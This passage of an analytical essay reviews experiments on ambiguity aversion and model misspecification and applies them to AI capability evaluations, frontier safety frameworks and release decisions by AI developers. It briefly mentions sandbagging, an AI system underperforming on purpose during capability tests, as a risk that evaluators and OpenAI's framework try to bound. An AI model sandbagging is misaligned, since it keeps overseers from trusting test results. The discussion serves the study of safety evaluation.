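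The students had good reason to answer honestly. Before each session, a volunteer picked two sealed envelopes, one containing a bet and the other one of the twelve choices. That choice would determine everyone's payment, but nobody opened the envelopes until all the students had finished.

### What the students gave up

On average, the students would give up 8.4% of the expected payoff to avoid model ambiguity and a further 5.3% to avoid misspecification. A 2018 version of the study by Aydogan and colleagues gives the average certainty equivalents.

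| Bet | 0/100 version | 25/75 version |
|---|---|---|
| Compound risk | €9.46 | €8.12 |
| Model ambiguity | €8.31 | €7.75 |
| Misspecification | €7.87 | €7.43 |

The students valued simple risk at €9.55 and the deck of unknown composition at €7.30. At the end they also valued a standard Ellsberg deck, 100 cards in an unknown mixture, at €7.75. The 45-cent gap between the two unknown decks could easily be due to chance.

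The evidence is weaker for a misspecification premium than for an ambiguity premium, especially in the 25/75 version, where the misspecification premium averaged 37 cents and was statistically significant only at the 10% level. In the 0/100 version, it averaged 50 cents and was significant at the 5% level.

These averages are small compared with the gaps in the choice list. A student who switched one row earlier usually lowered her certainty equivalent by €2. An average premium of 50 cents could therefore mean that a quarter of the students switched one row earlier and the rest didn't change their answers.

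In the 25/75 version, the two-stage format mattered more than either kind of unknown probability. The students valued the compound-risk bet about €1.40 less than the simple-risk bet, although both gave a known 50% chance. In the 0/100 version, the difference was only 10 cents, probably because drawing the deck already decides the bet and leaves nothing to calculate.

### Why the averages don't add up

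For any one student, the ambiguity and misspecification premiums must add up to the combined premium for both layers, because the certainty equivalent of the ambiguity bet cancels out. The published averages don't add up, since the separate premiums of 8.4% and 5.3% total 13.7%, but the combined premium is 10.5%.

| Average premium | 0/100 version | 25/75 version | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
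| Model ambiguity | €1.11 | €0.50 | €0.84 |
| Misspecification | €0.50 | €0.37 | €0.53 |
| Sum of the two | €1.61 | €0.87 | €1.37 |
| Both layers, calculated directly | €1.48 | €0.67 | €1.05 |

The cause is missing data. Aydogan and colleagues dropped 36 lists, from 13 students, in which the student switched back and forth, never switched, or switched in the wrong direction. A student whose ambiguity list was unusable was left out of the average for each separate premium but still counted in the average for both layers together. The averages therefore cover slightly different groups of 116 to 122 students.

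The misspecification premium for both versions together, €0.53, is also odd because it is higher than the premium for either version alone. Those premiums are €0.50 and €0.37, which average about €0.44. Apparently students with usable lists for only one version counted as much as students with usable lists for both, and a few of the students with only one had large premiums.

Other calculations give a smaller misspecification premium. Subtracting the average certainty equivalents gives an ambiguity premium of 7.6% and a misspecification premium of 3.8%, which do add up to the combined 11.4%. Aydogan and colleagues also ran a regression on all the usable lists, allowing for each student's general level of caution. The estimated gap between the misspecification and ambiguity bets was 41 cents, or 4.1% of the expected payoff (p = 0.016). About 4% therefore seems a better summary than 5.3%. The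 premium is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it is roughly half the size of the ambiguity premium.

### Four types of student

Averages can conceal large differences between people, so Aydogan and colleagues sorted the students by how they treated the bets.

| How the student valued the bets | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Valued them all equally | 19.7% |
| Valued simple and compound risk equally, but reacted to unknown probabilities | 31.2% |
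| Reacted to two-stage bets, but not to unknown probabilities | 8.1% |
| Reacted to both | 41.0% |

A student who fell into different groups in the 0/100 and 25/75 versions counted as half a member of each. Carelessly switching one row too early on a single list would remove someone from the group that valued all the bets equally, so the true share of that group may be higher than 19.7%.

The classification did predict behaviour that Aydogan and colleagues hadn't used to make it. Of the students who valued all the other bets equally, 83% also valued the deck of unknown composition the same as simple risk. Of the remaining students, 77% valued it differently.

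About 72% of the students reacted to unknown probabilities, but not all of them would pay to avoid a missing model. Some disliked model ambiguity but didn't care whether the list was complete, and others preferred the more uncertain bets.

### Halevy and the trouble with compound lotteries

People might show Ellsberg's result without having any special attitude to unknown probabilities. A person might think of the unknown urn as a two-stage lottery that first selects the mixture of balls and then draws one. Under the laws of probability, the two stages combine into a single 50% chance. If she doesn't combine them, or dislikes two-stage lotteries, she will avoid the unknown urn even if she treats her own guesses exactly like known probabilities.

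Yoram Halevy tested this connection in *Ellsberg Revisited* (2007). His 142 participants valued a simple 50% bet, a bet on a ten-ball Ellsberg urn, and two compound lotteries with known probabilities. The first stage settled the result of one lottery. The other used a ten-ball urn in which each of the 11 possible mixtures was equally likely.

Participants' attitudes to compound lotteries and to ambiguity were closely connected. Aydogan and colleagues report that 23 of Halevy's participants valued the compound lotteries the same as the simple bet, and that 22 of those 23 were neutral to ambiguity, compared with only six of the other 119. If this pattern held generally, ambiguity aversion would look like difficulty with probability calculations, and a developer would have less reason to build it into a release decision.

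Other researchers have looked for the same pattern. Mohammed Abdellaoui, Peter Klibanoff and Laetitia Placido used a set-up close to Halevy's. Mark Dean and Pietro Ortoleva ran a version, as did Soo Hong Chew, Bin Miao and Songfa Zhong, and Sasha Prokosheva ran one with children. The table shows how many people in each experiment valued compound and simple risk equally, and how many of those were neutral to ambiguity.

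| Experiment | Participants | Valued compound and simple risk equally | Also neutral to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halevy (2007) | 142 | 23 | 22 (96%) |
| Abdellaoui and colleagues (2015) | 115 | 17 | 13 (76%) |
| Dean and Ortoleva (2015) | 148 | 30 | 27 (90%) |
| Prokosheva (2016) | 135 | 56 | 46 (82%) |
| Chew and colleagues (2017) | 188 | 31 | 30 (97%) |
| Aydogan and colleagues (2018) | 116 | 37 | 22 (59%) |

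The researchers used different lotteries, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Halevy's second compound lottery has 11 possible mixtures, while the students at Bocconi never faced more than two. Easier lotteries probably let more people see that a compound bet is worth the same as a simple one, including people who still dislike unknown probabilities.

Comparing students by numerical skill supports this interpretation. Aydogan and colleagues gave the students a six-question probability test and identified 55 with strong skills and 40 with weak ones. Among students with weak skills, 69% of those who valued compound and simple risk equally were neutral to ambiguity, compared with 22% of the others. Among students with strong skills, the figures were 57% and 35%, a difference that could be due to chance.

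Among students with strong numerical skills, the link between being neutral to ambiguity and valuing bets with unknown proportions of two stated decks the same as simple risk was no weaker. Of the 17 strong students who valued those bets the same as simple risk, 14 were neutral to ambiguity, compared with 10 of the other 38. Strong students who disliked the deck of unknown composition were therefore mostly reacting to the unknown probabilities rather than to an extra stage in the bet.

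### Policymakers at the Paris climate conference

*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (Berger and Bosetti, 2016) studied students as well as policymakers recruited at the United Nations climate conference in Paris. The policymakers are closer than the students to the people who decide on AI safeguards, because climate negotiators also have to act on expert models that disagree.

When the compound lotteries were simple enough, most participants valued them as ordinary probability theory requires. But they treated unknown probabilities differently from known ones, and most weren't neutral to ambiguity. Their attitudes to Ellsberg's kind of bet were much more closely related to their attitudes to unknown probabilities than to their attitudes to two-stage lotteries with known probabilities. Ambiguity aversion among these participants is therefore hard to dismiss as a mistake in arithmetic.

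Berger and Bosetti also estimated how ambiguity aversion changes with the size of the stakes. Their data fit constant relative ambiguity aversion, which means that if everything a person has at stake becomes ten times larger, her premium does too. Under the relative-entropy rule described earlier, the premium grows faster than the stakes when λ is fixed, so a developer who wanted to match the measured attitudes would have to raise λ in proportion to the stakes. But their result concerns disagreement among known possibilities, and attitudes to missing ones could change differently with the stakes.

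### Complexity

The misspecification bet takes longer to explain than the others, so students might have valued it less because they found it confusing. Aydogan and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with 84 professionals at the International Congress of Actuaries in Berlin. Most had advanced training in mathematics, statistics or actuarial science, and they had worked in insurance and finance for an average of 13 years. The prize was €200, but only one participant in ten received a payment.

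The actuaries handled compound risk better than the students. On average they valued it about the same as simple risk, and only 17% of them reacted to the two-stage format, compared with 49% of the students. But they would still give up 13.1% of the expected payoff to avoid model ambiguity and misspecification together, slightly more than the students' 10.5%. Similar shares of the two groups, 28% of the actuaries and 31% of the students, reacted only to unknown probabilities.

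This is good evidence that difficulty with two-stage probabilities doesn't explain the combined premium. It is weaker evidence about misspecification, because the published article gives the actuaries' average only for both layers together. The average values fell from compound risk to ambiguity to misspecification, but most of that drop could have come from ambiguity.

Related experiments by Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, three members of the same team, also count against complexity as a general explanation of ambiguity aversion. *Economic Rationality* (2019) compared risk professionals with social science students and found ambiguity aversion in both groups. *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion* found that attitudes to complexity partly explained ambiguity attitudes, but only for less sophisticated participants.

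The students valued the bet on the deck of unknown composition less than any other, even though they had almost nothing to read or calculate for it. Complex descriptions may still lower the value people place on some bets, but vagueness lowers it even when the description is short.

### Order and comparison

A student who sees an ambiguity bet followed by a misspecification bet might value the second one less only because it looks worse by comparison. The main experiment reduced this problem by randomizing the order of the eight main bets for each student. Aydogan and colleagues found no correlation between a bet's position and the value students gave it, either for any single bet or for all of them together.

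But random order can't prevent people from comparing bets, so Aydogan and colleagues ran another experiment on the recruitment platform Prolific. They randomly assigned 277 students to the compound-risk bets, 229 to the ambiguity bets and 234 to the misspecification bets. The prize was £20, and the sure amounts rose in steps of £1, which made the certainty equivalents more precise.

The premium for both layers was 11.2% of the expected payoff, close to the figure from the laboratory. Each participant saw only one of the three kinds of bet, so comparisons between them can't have caused the premium. Participants could still compare their bets with simple risk and the deck of unknown composition, which all three groups saw.

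In the published tests, the three groups valued their bets differently (p = 0.004 for the 0/100 version and p = 0.024 for the 25/75 version). That result could arise even if the ambiguity and misspecification groups gave similar answers, as long as both differed from the compound-risk group. The follow-ups are therefore stronger evidence that people react to unknown probabilities than that they react separately to missing models. The clearest evidence for the separate reaction still comes from the 125 students in the laboratory.

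### Suspicion

People may also avoid an unknown urn because they think someone has rigged it. Chen and Schonger (2022) point out in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* that in a typical Ellsberg experiment, someone else knows the probabilities and the bettor doesn't. Refusing to bet against a better-informed opponent is sensible and doesn't show a dislike of uncertainty itself.

Aydogan and colleagues took several precautions against this. Each student chose her own winning colour, so an organiser who wanted to cheat would have had to guess it in advance. A collaborator prepared the decks and stayed out of the room, and the experimenters who were present knew no more about the decks than the students did. The students could also inspect everything afterwards.

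The collaborator still knew what was in the decks, so the design doesn't fully meet Chen and Schonger's objection. But suspicion poorly explains the misspecification premium in the 0/100 version. A dishonest organiser could already have filled almost the entire ambiguity pile with decks of the losing colour, so being allowed to include other mixtures would not have made cheating easier.

### How closely the decks resemble a missing model

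In the misspecification bet, the bettor can still list everything that might be missing, because every deck must have a proportion of black cards between 0 and 100%. In the 2018 version, Aydogan and colleagues acknowledge that one could interpret the bet as model ambiguity with a longer list. They defend it as a good proxy for misspecification because researchers often use that term for this kind of additional uncertainty.

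We can use the 0/100 version to tell what kind of attitude the students had. In that version, the worst listed deck already has no cards of the winning colour, so an unlisted deck can't be worse. Someone who uses the worst-case rule would therefore put no value on either the ambiguity bet or the misspecification bet. Under the smooth rule, people averse to ambiguity should like the misspecification bet at least as much as the ambiguity bet, since mixed decks are less extreme than decks of a single colour. Changing λ in the relative-entropy rule makes no difference either, because that rule never moves a probability away from 0 or 100%.

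The students nevertheless gave up about 50 cents to avoid the misspecification bet. They seem to have disliked having less information about what was in the pile, since fear of an outcome worse than those on the list can't explain their choice.

The 25/75 version is closer to an evaluator's fear that the true probability of a capability is higher than any model's estimate, because an unlisted deck could be worse than both listed ones. But this version also had the weaker result. The experiment gives moderate evidence that people dislike an incomplete list, and only slight evidence that they guard against something worse than the listed models.

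Most of the students were also far less cautious than the worst-case rule. Under that rule, a student would value the ambiguity bet at nothing in the 0/100 version, and a risk-neutral student would value it at €5 in the 25/75 version. On average, the students valued it at €8.31 and €7.75. An evaluator who adopts the worst-case rule, or the more cautious misspecification rule, can't claim to share the usual attitude in these experiments.

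In the running case, ordinary release has an expected loss of 10 units under the 10% model, so a developer would need a premium of more than 2 units, or 20%, before choosing safeguards that cost 12. The students' misspecification premium of about 4% would add only 0.4 units, and the actuaries' 13.1% for both layers would add 1.3. This comparison is very rough because the participants were betting on a gain with an even chance of winning, while the developer faces a large and improbable loss that would fall mostly on other people.

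The students also knew that at least half of the decks matched the descriptions, and had no reason to think any others would favour the losing colour. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging has no such limit on how often her models are wrong, and she knows which direction the error would take. Aydogan and colleagues conjecture that misspecification matters more in real decisions than it did in their laboratory, and these differences make that plausible.

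## Measuring attitudes to real forecasts and expert reports

The deck experiments worked because nobody had a reason to expect red more than black. Forecasts of AI capabilities lack this symmetry. If an evaluator turns down a bet that the next leading system will score above 60% on a hacking test, she may dislike unknown probabilities or think such a high score is unlikely. To measure her attitude to unknown probabilities, an experimenter has to separate it from her beliefs about the score without knowing what those beliefs are.

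### Matching probabilities

The experimenter first finds the participant's matching probability for the event, in this case a score above 60%. This is the known chance of winning a prize that she finds exactly as good as a bet that pays the same prize if the event happens. He offers her a choice between €20 if the score is above 60% and €20 with a known chance of 5%, then 10%, 15% and so on. If she prefers the bet on the score until the known chance reaches about 20%, her matching probability is about 20%. Both options pay the same prize, so her attitude to ordinary risk doesn't affect the result.

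The 20% still reflects both belief and attitude. *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* (Baillon, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a method for separating them. The experimenter divides the future into three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and finds six matching probabilities, one for each outcome and one for each pair.

Whatever she believes, her probabilities for the three outcomes add up to 1. Her probabilities for the three pairs add up to 2, because each outcome belongs to two pairs. If she treated her own beliefs exactly like known probabilities, her matching probabilities would therefore average 1/3 for single outcomes and 2/3 for pairs. That is true whether she thinks the outcomes are equally likely or puts 90% on one of them, so any departure from these averages reflects her attitude. There are two indices:

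aversion = 1 − (average for single outcomes + average for pairs)

insensitivity = 1 − 3 × (average for pairs − average for single outcomes)

Both are zero for someone who treats her beliefs like known probabilities. In this invented example, a forecaster bets on the next leading system's score and gives these answers.

| Outcome she bets on | Matching probability |
|---|---|
| Below 40% | 0.20 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.35 |
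| Above 60% | 0.20 |
| 60% or below | 0.60 |
| 40% or above | 0.60 |
| Below 40% or above 60% | 0.45 |

The single outcomes average 0.25 and the pairs average 0.55. Her aversion index is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, and her insensitivity index is 1 − 3 × 0.30 = 0.10.

The aversion index measures how much of her chance of winning she would give up in order to bet on known odds. Her beliefs about the six events must average 50%, but her matching probabilities average 40%, so she would give up a fifth. The insensitivity index measures how weakly her bets respond to her beliefs. If new evidence raised her probability of a high score by 20 percentage points, her matching probability would rise by about 18 points.

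A second forecaster might have matching probabilities of 0.40 for each single outcome and 0.60 for each pair. Her aversion index is zero, which means she doesn't dislike unknown odds on average, but her insensitivity index is 0.40, which means she treats likely and unlikely outcomes too much alike. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021), which generalises the method, points out that such a person undervalues precautions. If a safeguard cut the chance of harm from 50% to 20%, she would respond as if it had cut the chance by only 18 percentage points.

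Treating betting odds as beliefs can lead to mistakes here. The first forecaster's matching probabilities for the three single outcomes add up to only 75%. If her bets vary linearly with her beliefs, she thinks the chance of a score above 60% is about 28%, though she bets as if it were 20%.

### Stock prices and the weather

In the first version of their paper, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016) tried the method on 104 students in Rotterdam. The students bet on whether the Amsterdam stock index would fall by more than 0.2%, rise by more than 0.2% or do neither during the roughly 25-minute experiment. Those who could take their time had an aversion index of −0.07, a slight preference for unknown odds that could be due to chance. Their insensitivity index was about 0.15.

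Other students had only 25 seconds for each choice. Their insensitivity index was higher, at 0.34, but their aversion index was about the same as the unhurried group's. That makes sense if insensitivity comes from difficulty judging the odds and aversion is a matter of taste. Both indices were fairly stable when the students answered a second set of questions.

Better information seems to reduce insensitivity too. In *Learning under ambiguity*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013) gave 64 finance students increasing amounts of information about newly listed shares. The students became more sensitive to likelihood but no less pessimistic. In *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*, Henkel (2022) asked people to bet on future weather and to say how precise their probabilities were. For more distant weather, they gave wider probability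 ranges and their bets became less sensitive to likelihood. People who gave wider ranges were also more insensitive, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.54, but they were no more averse to ambiguity.

If evaluators are similar, better tests should make their decisions follow the probabilities more closely but should not make the evaluators more comfortable with unknown odds. The stock-index result is also a reason not to assume that evaluators share the aversion seen in the deck experiments. Nobody could have rigged the Amsterdam stock exchange against the students, and many of them probably knew more about share prices than about a stranger's cards.

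### Conflicting experts and vague experts

Evaluators often have to act on other people's estimates. In the running case, one expert might say 2% and another 10%, or both might say "somewhere between 2% and 10%". The midpoint is 6% either way, but people may respond differently to the two situations.

The psychologist Michael Smithson suggested that people are more disturbed by two believable sources that conflict than by equally uninformative ones that agree. Gajdos and Vergnaud report in *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information* that Smithson found support for this among students and that Laure Cabantous later confirmed it with professional actuaries.

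Two later experiments found a different pattern for losses. In the first, 61 engineering students in Paris imagined that they might lose €1,000 and read two experts' assessments of the risk. The researchers then found the sure loss each student considered as bad as the risk. The table gives the average sure losses for a risk with a midpoint of 10%.

| What the experts say | Equivalent sure loss |
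|---|---|
| Both say 10% | €146 |
| One says 0% and the other says 20% | €102 |
| Both say between 0% and 20% | €221 |

The students treated even the agreed 10% risk as worse than its expected loss of €100, which is common for small known probabilities. They disliked the vague reports much more, with a matching probability of 19%, but the conflicting reports made the risk seem smaller, with a matching probability of 6%.

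Differences of that size could change a release decision. A developer that treated the vague reports as a 19% risk would accept a loss of 12 units to have the safeguards. If it treated the conflicting reports as a 6% risk, it wouldn't accept even a loss of 8 units.

The researchers think people give extra weight to experts who express certainty. A student who combined estimates of 0% and 20% into 6% would have given 70% of the weight to the expert who said 0%. That may be sensible, because an expert who rules out a loss might know something the other doesn't. But it also rewards experts who exaggerate their confidence, so the researchers recommend paying experts in a way that makes honesty their best strategy.

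In the second experiment, 63 students in Rotterdam also stated their beliefs directly. When one expert said 80% and the other said 100%, the students put the probability at 91% on average. The difference from the 90% midpoint was statistically significant, but only one percentage point. Their matching probabilities for the conflicting reports no longer differed from the midpoint at either 10% or 90%.

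The vague reports still had a clear effect: when the midpoint was 10%, the matching probability was 16%. The evidence that vagueness makes an unlikely loss seem worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that people over-trust experts who sound certain. Neither experiment used real losses, and the students were paid the same whatever they chose.

An evaluator can check whether certainty affects how she weighs the experts on her own panel. If one expert says a capability is impossible and another gives it a 20% chance, she should ask what the first expert knows before giving him more weight.

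### Do experts have a single probability?

Most procedures for questioning experts assume that each expert has a definite probability to report. In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*, Millner, Calel and colleagues (2012) tested this assumption by studying 29 climate scientists' beliefs about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

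Each scientist first gave a median estimate and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The researchers then offered bets based on those answers. Suppose a scientist said that climate sensitivity was equally likely to be above or below 3°C. She would first choose between betting on red and betting on blue in a draw from an urn with equal numbers of each. She would then choose between a bet that paid $50 if climate sensitivity was above 3°C and one that paid $50 if it was below. If she was indifferent both times, she would choose between the bet on "above 3°C" and the bet on red.

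Someone with a single probability for climate sensitivity should again be indifferent between the two bets, because she has in effect said that each has a 50% chance of winning. If she strictly prefers one, no single probability fits her choices. The scientists also took a version of Ellsberg's test with an urn of unknown composition.

| | Inconsistent on climate | Consistent on climate |
|---|---|---|
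| Inconsistent on Ellsberg's urn | 3 | 6 |
| Consistent on Ellsberg's urn | 2 | 18 |

Five of the 29 scientists (17%) made choices about climate that no single probability could explain, and nine (31%) did so with the urn. Inconsistency on climate was more common among those who were inconsistent with the urn (33%) than among the rest (10%). Millner and colleagues take this to suggest that unknown probabilities, rather than carelessness, caused the inconsistent choices about climate.

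The sample is too small to be conclusive. Their test gave a p-value of 0.083, and Fisher's exact test, a more conservative alternative, gives about 0.16. The link was stronger for bets at the 95th percentile (p = 0.045), where theory suggests that the temperature record is least informative about climate sensitivity. But 24 of the 29 scientists made no inconsistent choices about climate, so a single probability may be an adequate summary for most experts on a well-studied question.

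Millner and colleagues expect more inconsistency on less familiar quantities, and the dangerous capabilities of a new AI system are certainly less familiar. They also found no sign that scientists with wider ranges were more likely to be inconsistent. An evaluator therefore can't use the width of an expert's range to tell whether a single probability distribution represents what the expert knows. She would have to offer the expert bets, and Millner and colleagues think she should do so before asking for a range of probabilities. That is stricter than Hanea and colleagues' advice to ask for a range so that experts think harder.

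### When the bet is an unlikely loss

The deck experiments offered an even chance of a gain. People's attitudes to unknown odds seem to change when they face an unlikely loss instead, such as harm from a dangerous capability.

Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) tested attitudes to ambiguity in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* with more than 500 participants. Each participant saw only one kind of bet. Everyone started with €20, and some could win €20 more while others could lose what they had. The bet depended on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag of 100. There were two possible colours when the chance was 50% and ten when it was 10%. In the ambiguous version, nobody in the room knew how many chips of each colour the bag held.

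| Bet | Usual attitude to unknown odds in earlier studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | Dislike | Dislike |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | Preference | Neutral or preference |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | Preference | Neutral or preference |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | Dislike | Neutral or preference |

Earlier studies had found large effects for gains. In some, people treated an unknown chance averaging 50% like a known chance of about 30%, but treated one averaging 10% like a known chance of 20%. The published version, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*, confirms that when choices involve losses or lower probabilities, people are mostly neutral or prefer unknown odds.

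The last row of the table, on unlikely losses, matters most for capability evaluations, and the evidence for it conflicts. Earlier studies found that people disliked unknown odds when a loss was unlikely, and so did the Paris and Rotterdam experiments with vague experts. Kocher and colleagues didn't find this on average, but most of their participants were neutral in every condition. When they excluded those participants, the rest followed the earlier pattern, including a dislike of unknown odds for unlikely losses. These results don't justify assuming either that evaluators are averse to unknown odds or that their aversion disappears when the outcome is a loss.

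Releasing an AI system also brings benefits if all goes well, so it may be more like a bet that will probably win but could lose. Kocher and colleagues included such a bet, with a 90% chance of winning €10 and a 10% chance of losing €10, and found no significant preference between known and unknown odds.

Participants paid for losses out of money the experimenter had just given them, which may have weakened the results. Some probably saw losing their €20 as a missed gain. The alternative is to use hypothetical losses, as the Paris and Rotterdam experiments did, but these give people less reason to think hard.

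Insensitivity helps explain why an unlikely loss can seem worse when its probability is vague. A person who treats different chances too much alike moves them all towards 50%, which makes a small chance of losing seem larger. For the vague experts, the Paris students had an insensitivity index of 0.13 and an aversion index of 0.06. In a straight-line model, that insensitivity alone would turn a 10% risk into about 15%, and adding the aversion would bring it to 18%, close to the 19% the students gave. On this rough calculation, more than half of their extra caution came from insensitivity, which better information might reduce.

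The same line would turn the 2% risk in the running case into 11%, slightly worse than a known 10%. But that figure is unreliable, because behaviour becomes irregular at extreme probabilities, and Baillon and colleagues recommend using the indices only for events with probabilities between 5% and 95%. In *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018) found that people gave very unlikely events too much weight, especially when the events stood alone rather than as part of a larger one. If evaluators do the same, a vivid route to catastrophe could worry them more when presented alone than when listed with nine others.

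### A study of evaluators

None of these experiments tested people who evaluate AI systems. The participants were mostly students, with some actuaries and climate scientists, so we don't know whether evaluators have a distinct dislike of missing models. A fairly modest study could begin to answer this question.

The participants would be staff who run or interpret capability tests at AI companies, government institutes and research non-profits. If they vary as much as the students in the main deck experiment did, the study would need roughly 160 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a misspecification premium as large as the students' 4%. Recruiting so many specialists would be hard, so the researchers might need to ask each person for more choices. They could also recruit experienced AI forecasters, but should analyse the forecasters' choices separately.

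The bets would concern real test results that the participants haven't seen. An independent organisation would collect several hundred completed but unpublished evaluations. For each one, it would fit statistical models to a system's results on short tasks and record what they predict for its score on long tasks. The participants would bet on which of three ranges contains the actual long-task score. They would do this under three conditions:

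- **Short complete list.** Participants see two models' predictions, and the organisation guarantees that one of them is within five points of the true score.
- **Long complete list.** Participants see five models' predictions, with the same guarantee.
- **Incomplete list.** Participants see two predictions, but the guarantee covers only half of the evaluations in the pool. For the rest, both models may be badly wrong.

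The researchers would measure six matching probabilities in each condition and calculate both indices. Beliefs cancel out of the indices, so it wouldn't matter if participants expected higher scores in one condition than in another. Each participant would also give a best estimate and a range for every outcome, as in Henkel's study.

A higher aversion index for the incomplete list than for the short complete one wouldn't by itself show a distinct attitude to misspecification. An incomplete list leaves more possibilities open, and people might react to that as they do to a longer list of stated models. The researchers should therefore use a pilot study to choose a long list that makes people's ranges about as wide as the incomplete list does. If evaluators were still more averse to the incomplete list, they would be reacting to the missing models themselves.

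Suppose the aversion index was 0.10 for the short list and 0.15 for the long one. An index of 0.15 for the incomplete list would suggest that evaluators treat a missing model as additional ambiguity of the same kind. An index of 0.20 would be evidence that they dislike misspecification separately, and would justify giving it its own term in a description of how they decide. If only the insensitivity index rose, the most likely explanation would be that missing models make the odds harder to judge.

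Half of the bets should involve losses, with one range chosen so that most participants give it a chance of about 10%. For losses, the aversion index changes sign, because someone who dislikes unknown odds will accept a higher known chance of losing. Participants could earn €200 in a session several weeks earlier, so that the money feels like their own when they risk it. A sealed envelope would determine in advance which choice counts, as in the deck experiments.

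An experiment cannot impose the losses of a catastrophe, but some of the bets could affect people other than the participant. For example, the organisers could set aside €1,000 for a charity the participant supports and cancel the donation if the score falls in the bad range. This would at least show whether evaluators are more cautious on behalf of others than with their own money.

The participants would then make some unpaid release decisions like the one in the running case, with the same predictions and safeguards that cost 8 or 12 units, and the researchers could compare these with the paid bets. If evaluators who disliked incomplete lists in the bets also chose the 12-unit safeguards more often, after allowing for their stated probabilities, the bets would be a useful guide to how they make larger decisions. If there was no connection, a premium measured with €200 would be little help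 in predicting how the same people would act when thousands of lives were at risk.

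## What developers' and evaluators' decisions reveal

Nobody has yet run such a study, but developers already make release decisions under uncertainty and publish some of them. When a company adopts strong safeguards for a system that may not need them, the choice may reflect how much it dislikes uncertainty, a rule it wrote earlier, or some other reason.

### Doubt in the written rules

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a system without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Because a system could reach a CCL between rounds of tests, the company also sets lower "alert thresholds", which are "designed to flag when a CCL may be reached". The gap between an alert threshold and its CCL is a "safety buffer", an idea also included in the company's first framework in 2024.

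The buffer should be larger when systems improve faster. Suppose a developer tests every six months and wants to act before a system's time horizon reaches ten hours, the invented limit used earlier. If horizons double every 4.3 months, as in the linear growth curve for METR's data, they grow about 2.6-fold between tests, so the alert threshold should be about 3.8 hours. If they double every three months, the threshold should be 2.5 hours. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or change its alert thresholds "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate".

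The company can also raise a threshold after a system reaches it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the system is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable when the first threshold was too low. But an outsider can't tell whether the company raised the threshold because it learned something or because it became less cautious.

Such a buffer doesn't help if the test itself is misleading. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a separate provision for sandbagging, under which evaluators should find a way to overcome it or use "a conservative upper bound" based on results where the system did not hold back. The framework gives no method for calculating the bound.

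OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a system seems likely to cross a threshold, "even if a formal capability determination has not yet been made". It requires extra controls during development for systems it expects to reach the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release them.

Anthropic takes a different approach. It built its original policy on what Anthropic calls "if-then" commitments: if a system passed a stated capability level, stated safeguards would follow. In the April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that it can't give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a system has passed a threshold. It recommends instead that developers make "a strong argument" that their systems won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. This puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety, much as Bukkapatnam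 and Karuturi's test does, but without an error rate. (Anthropic brought a newer version, 3.4, into force on 8 July 2026.)

Alert thresholds allow for errors in forecasts, and OpenAI's upper bound allows for invalid tests. Both leave the amount of caution to judgement, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

### The decisions in order

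In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give people significant help with biological weapons. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the evidence included trials of how much the system helped people plan to acquire such weapons, expert red-teaming, and long virology tasks. Anthropic released the system with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming system, as having High capability in cybersecurity. It described both classifications as precautions and did not claim to have definitive evidence that either system had reached the High threshold.

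In June 2025, before the biology decision, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. It later recalled that its systems were approaching the High threshold at the time. By July it had done some of the work that a precautionary classification would require, so the classification required less additional work.

OpenAI's statements about GPT-6 Astra became more confident in less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It cited internal tests from "the past few days" and expert assessments, but gave no scores and did not say which results had been decisive. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI said it believed Astra did meet it. In November,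 it also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical.

The words "cannot rule out" are consistent with an estimate of 2%, 10% or 60%, but they show where OpenAI has put the burden of proof.

The wording of a finding can also have practical consequences. Under the April 2025 framework, if OpenAI found that a system had reached the Critical level, it would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August it had paused only part of its work on Astra. A company in that position has a reason to be careful about when it turns "cannot rule out" into a formal finding, whatever it believes about the system.

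Anthropic's 2026 decisions concern two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that can give people with basic technical training significant help with known kinds of weapons. CB-2 covers models that can help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not reached CB-2. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as past CB-1 but not CB-2, and in September did the same with Claude Opus 5.5.

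Anthropic judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give "limited" help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, and noted some uncertainty. "Limited" describes the size of an effect, and "treat as" describes what the company will do. Neither gives the probability that the capability is present.

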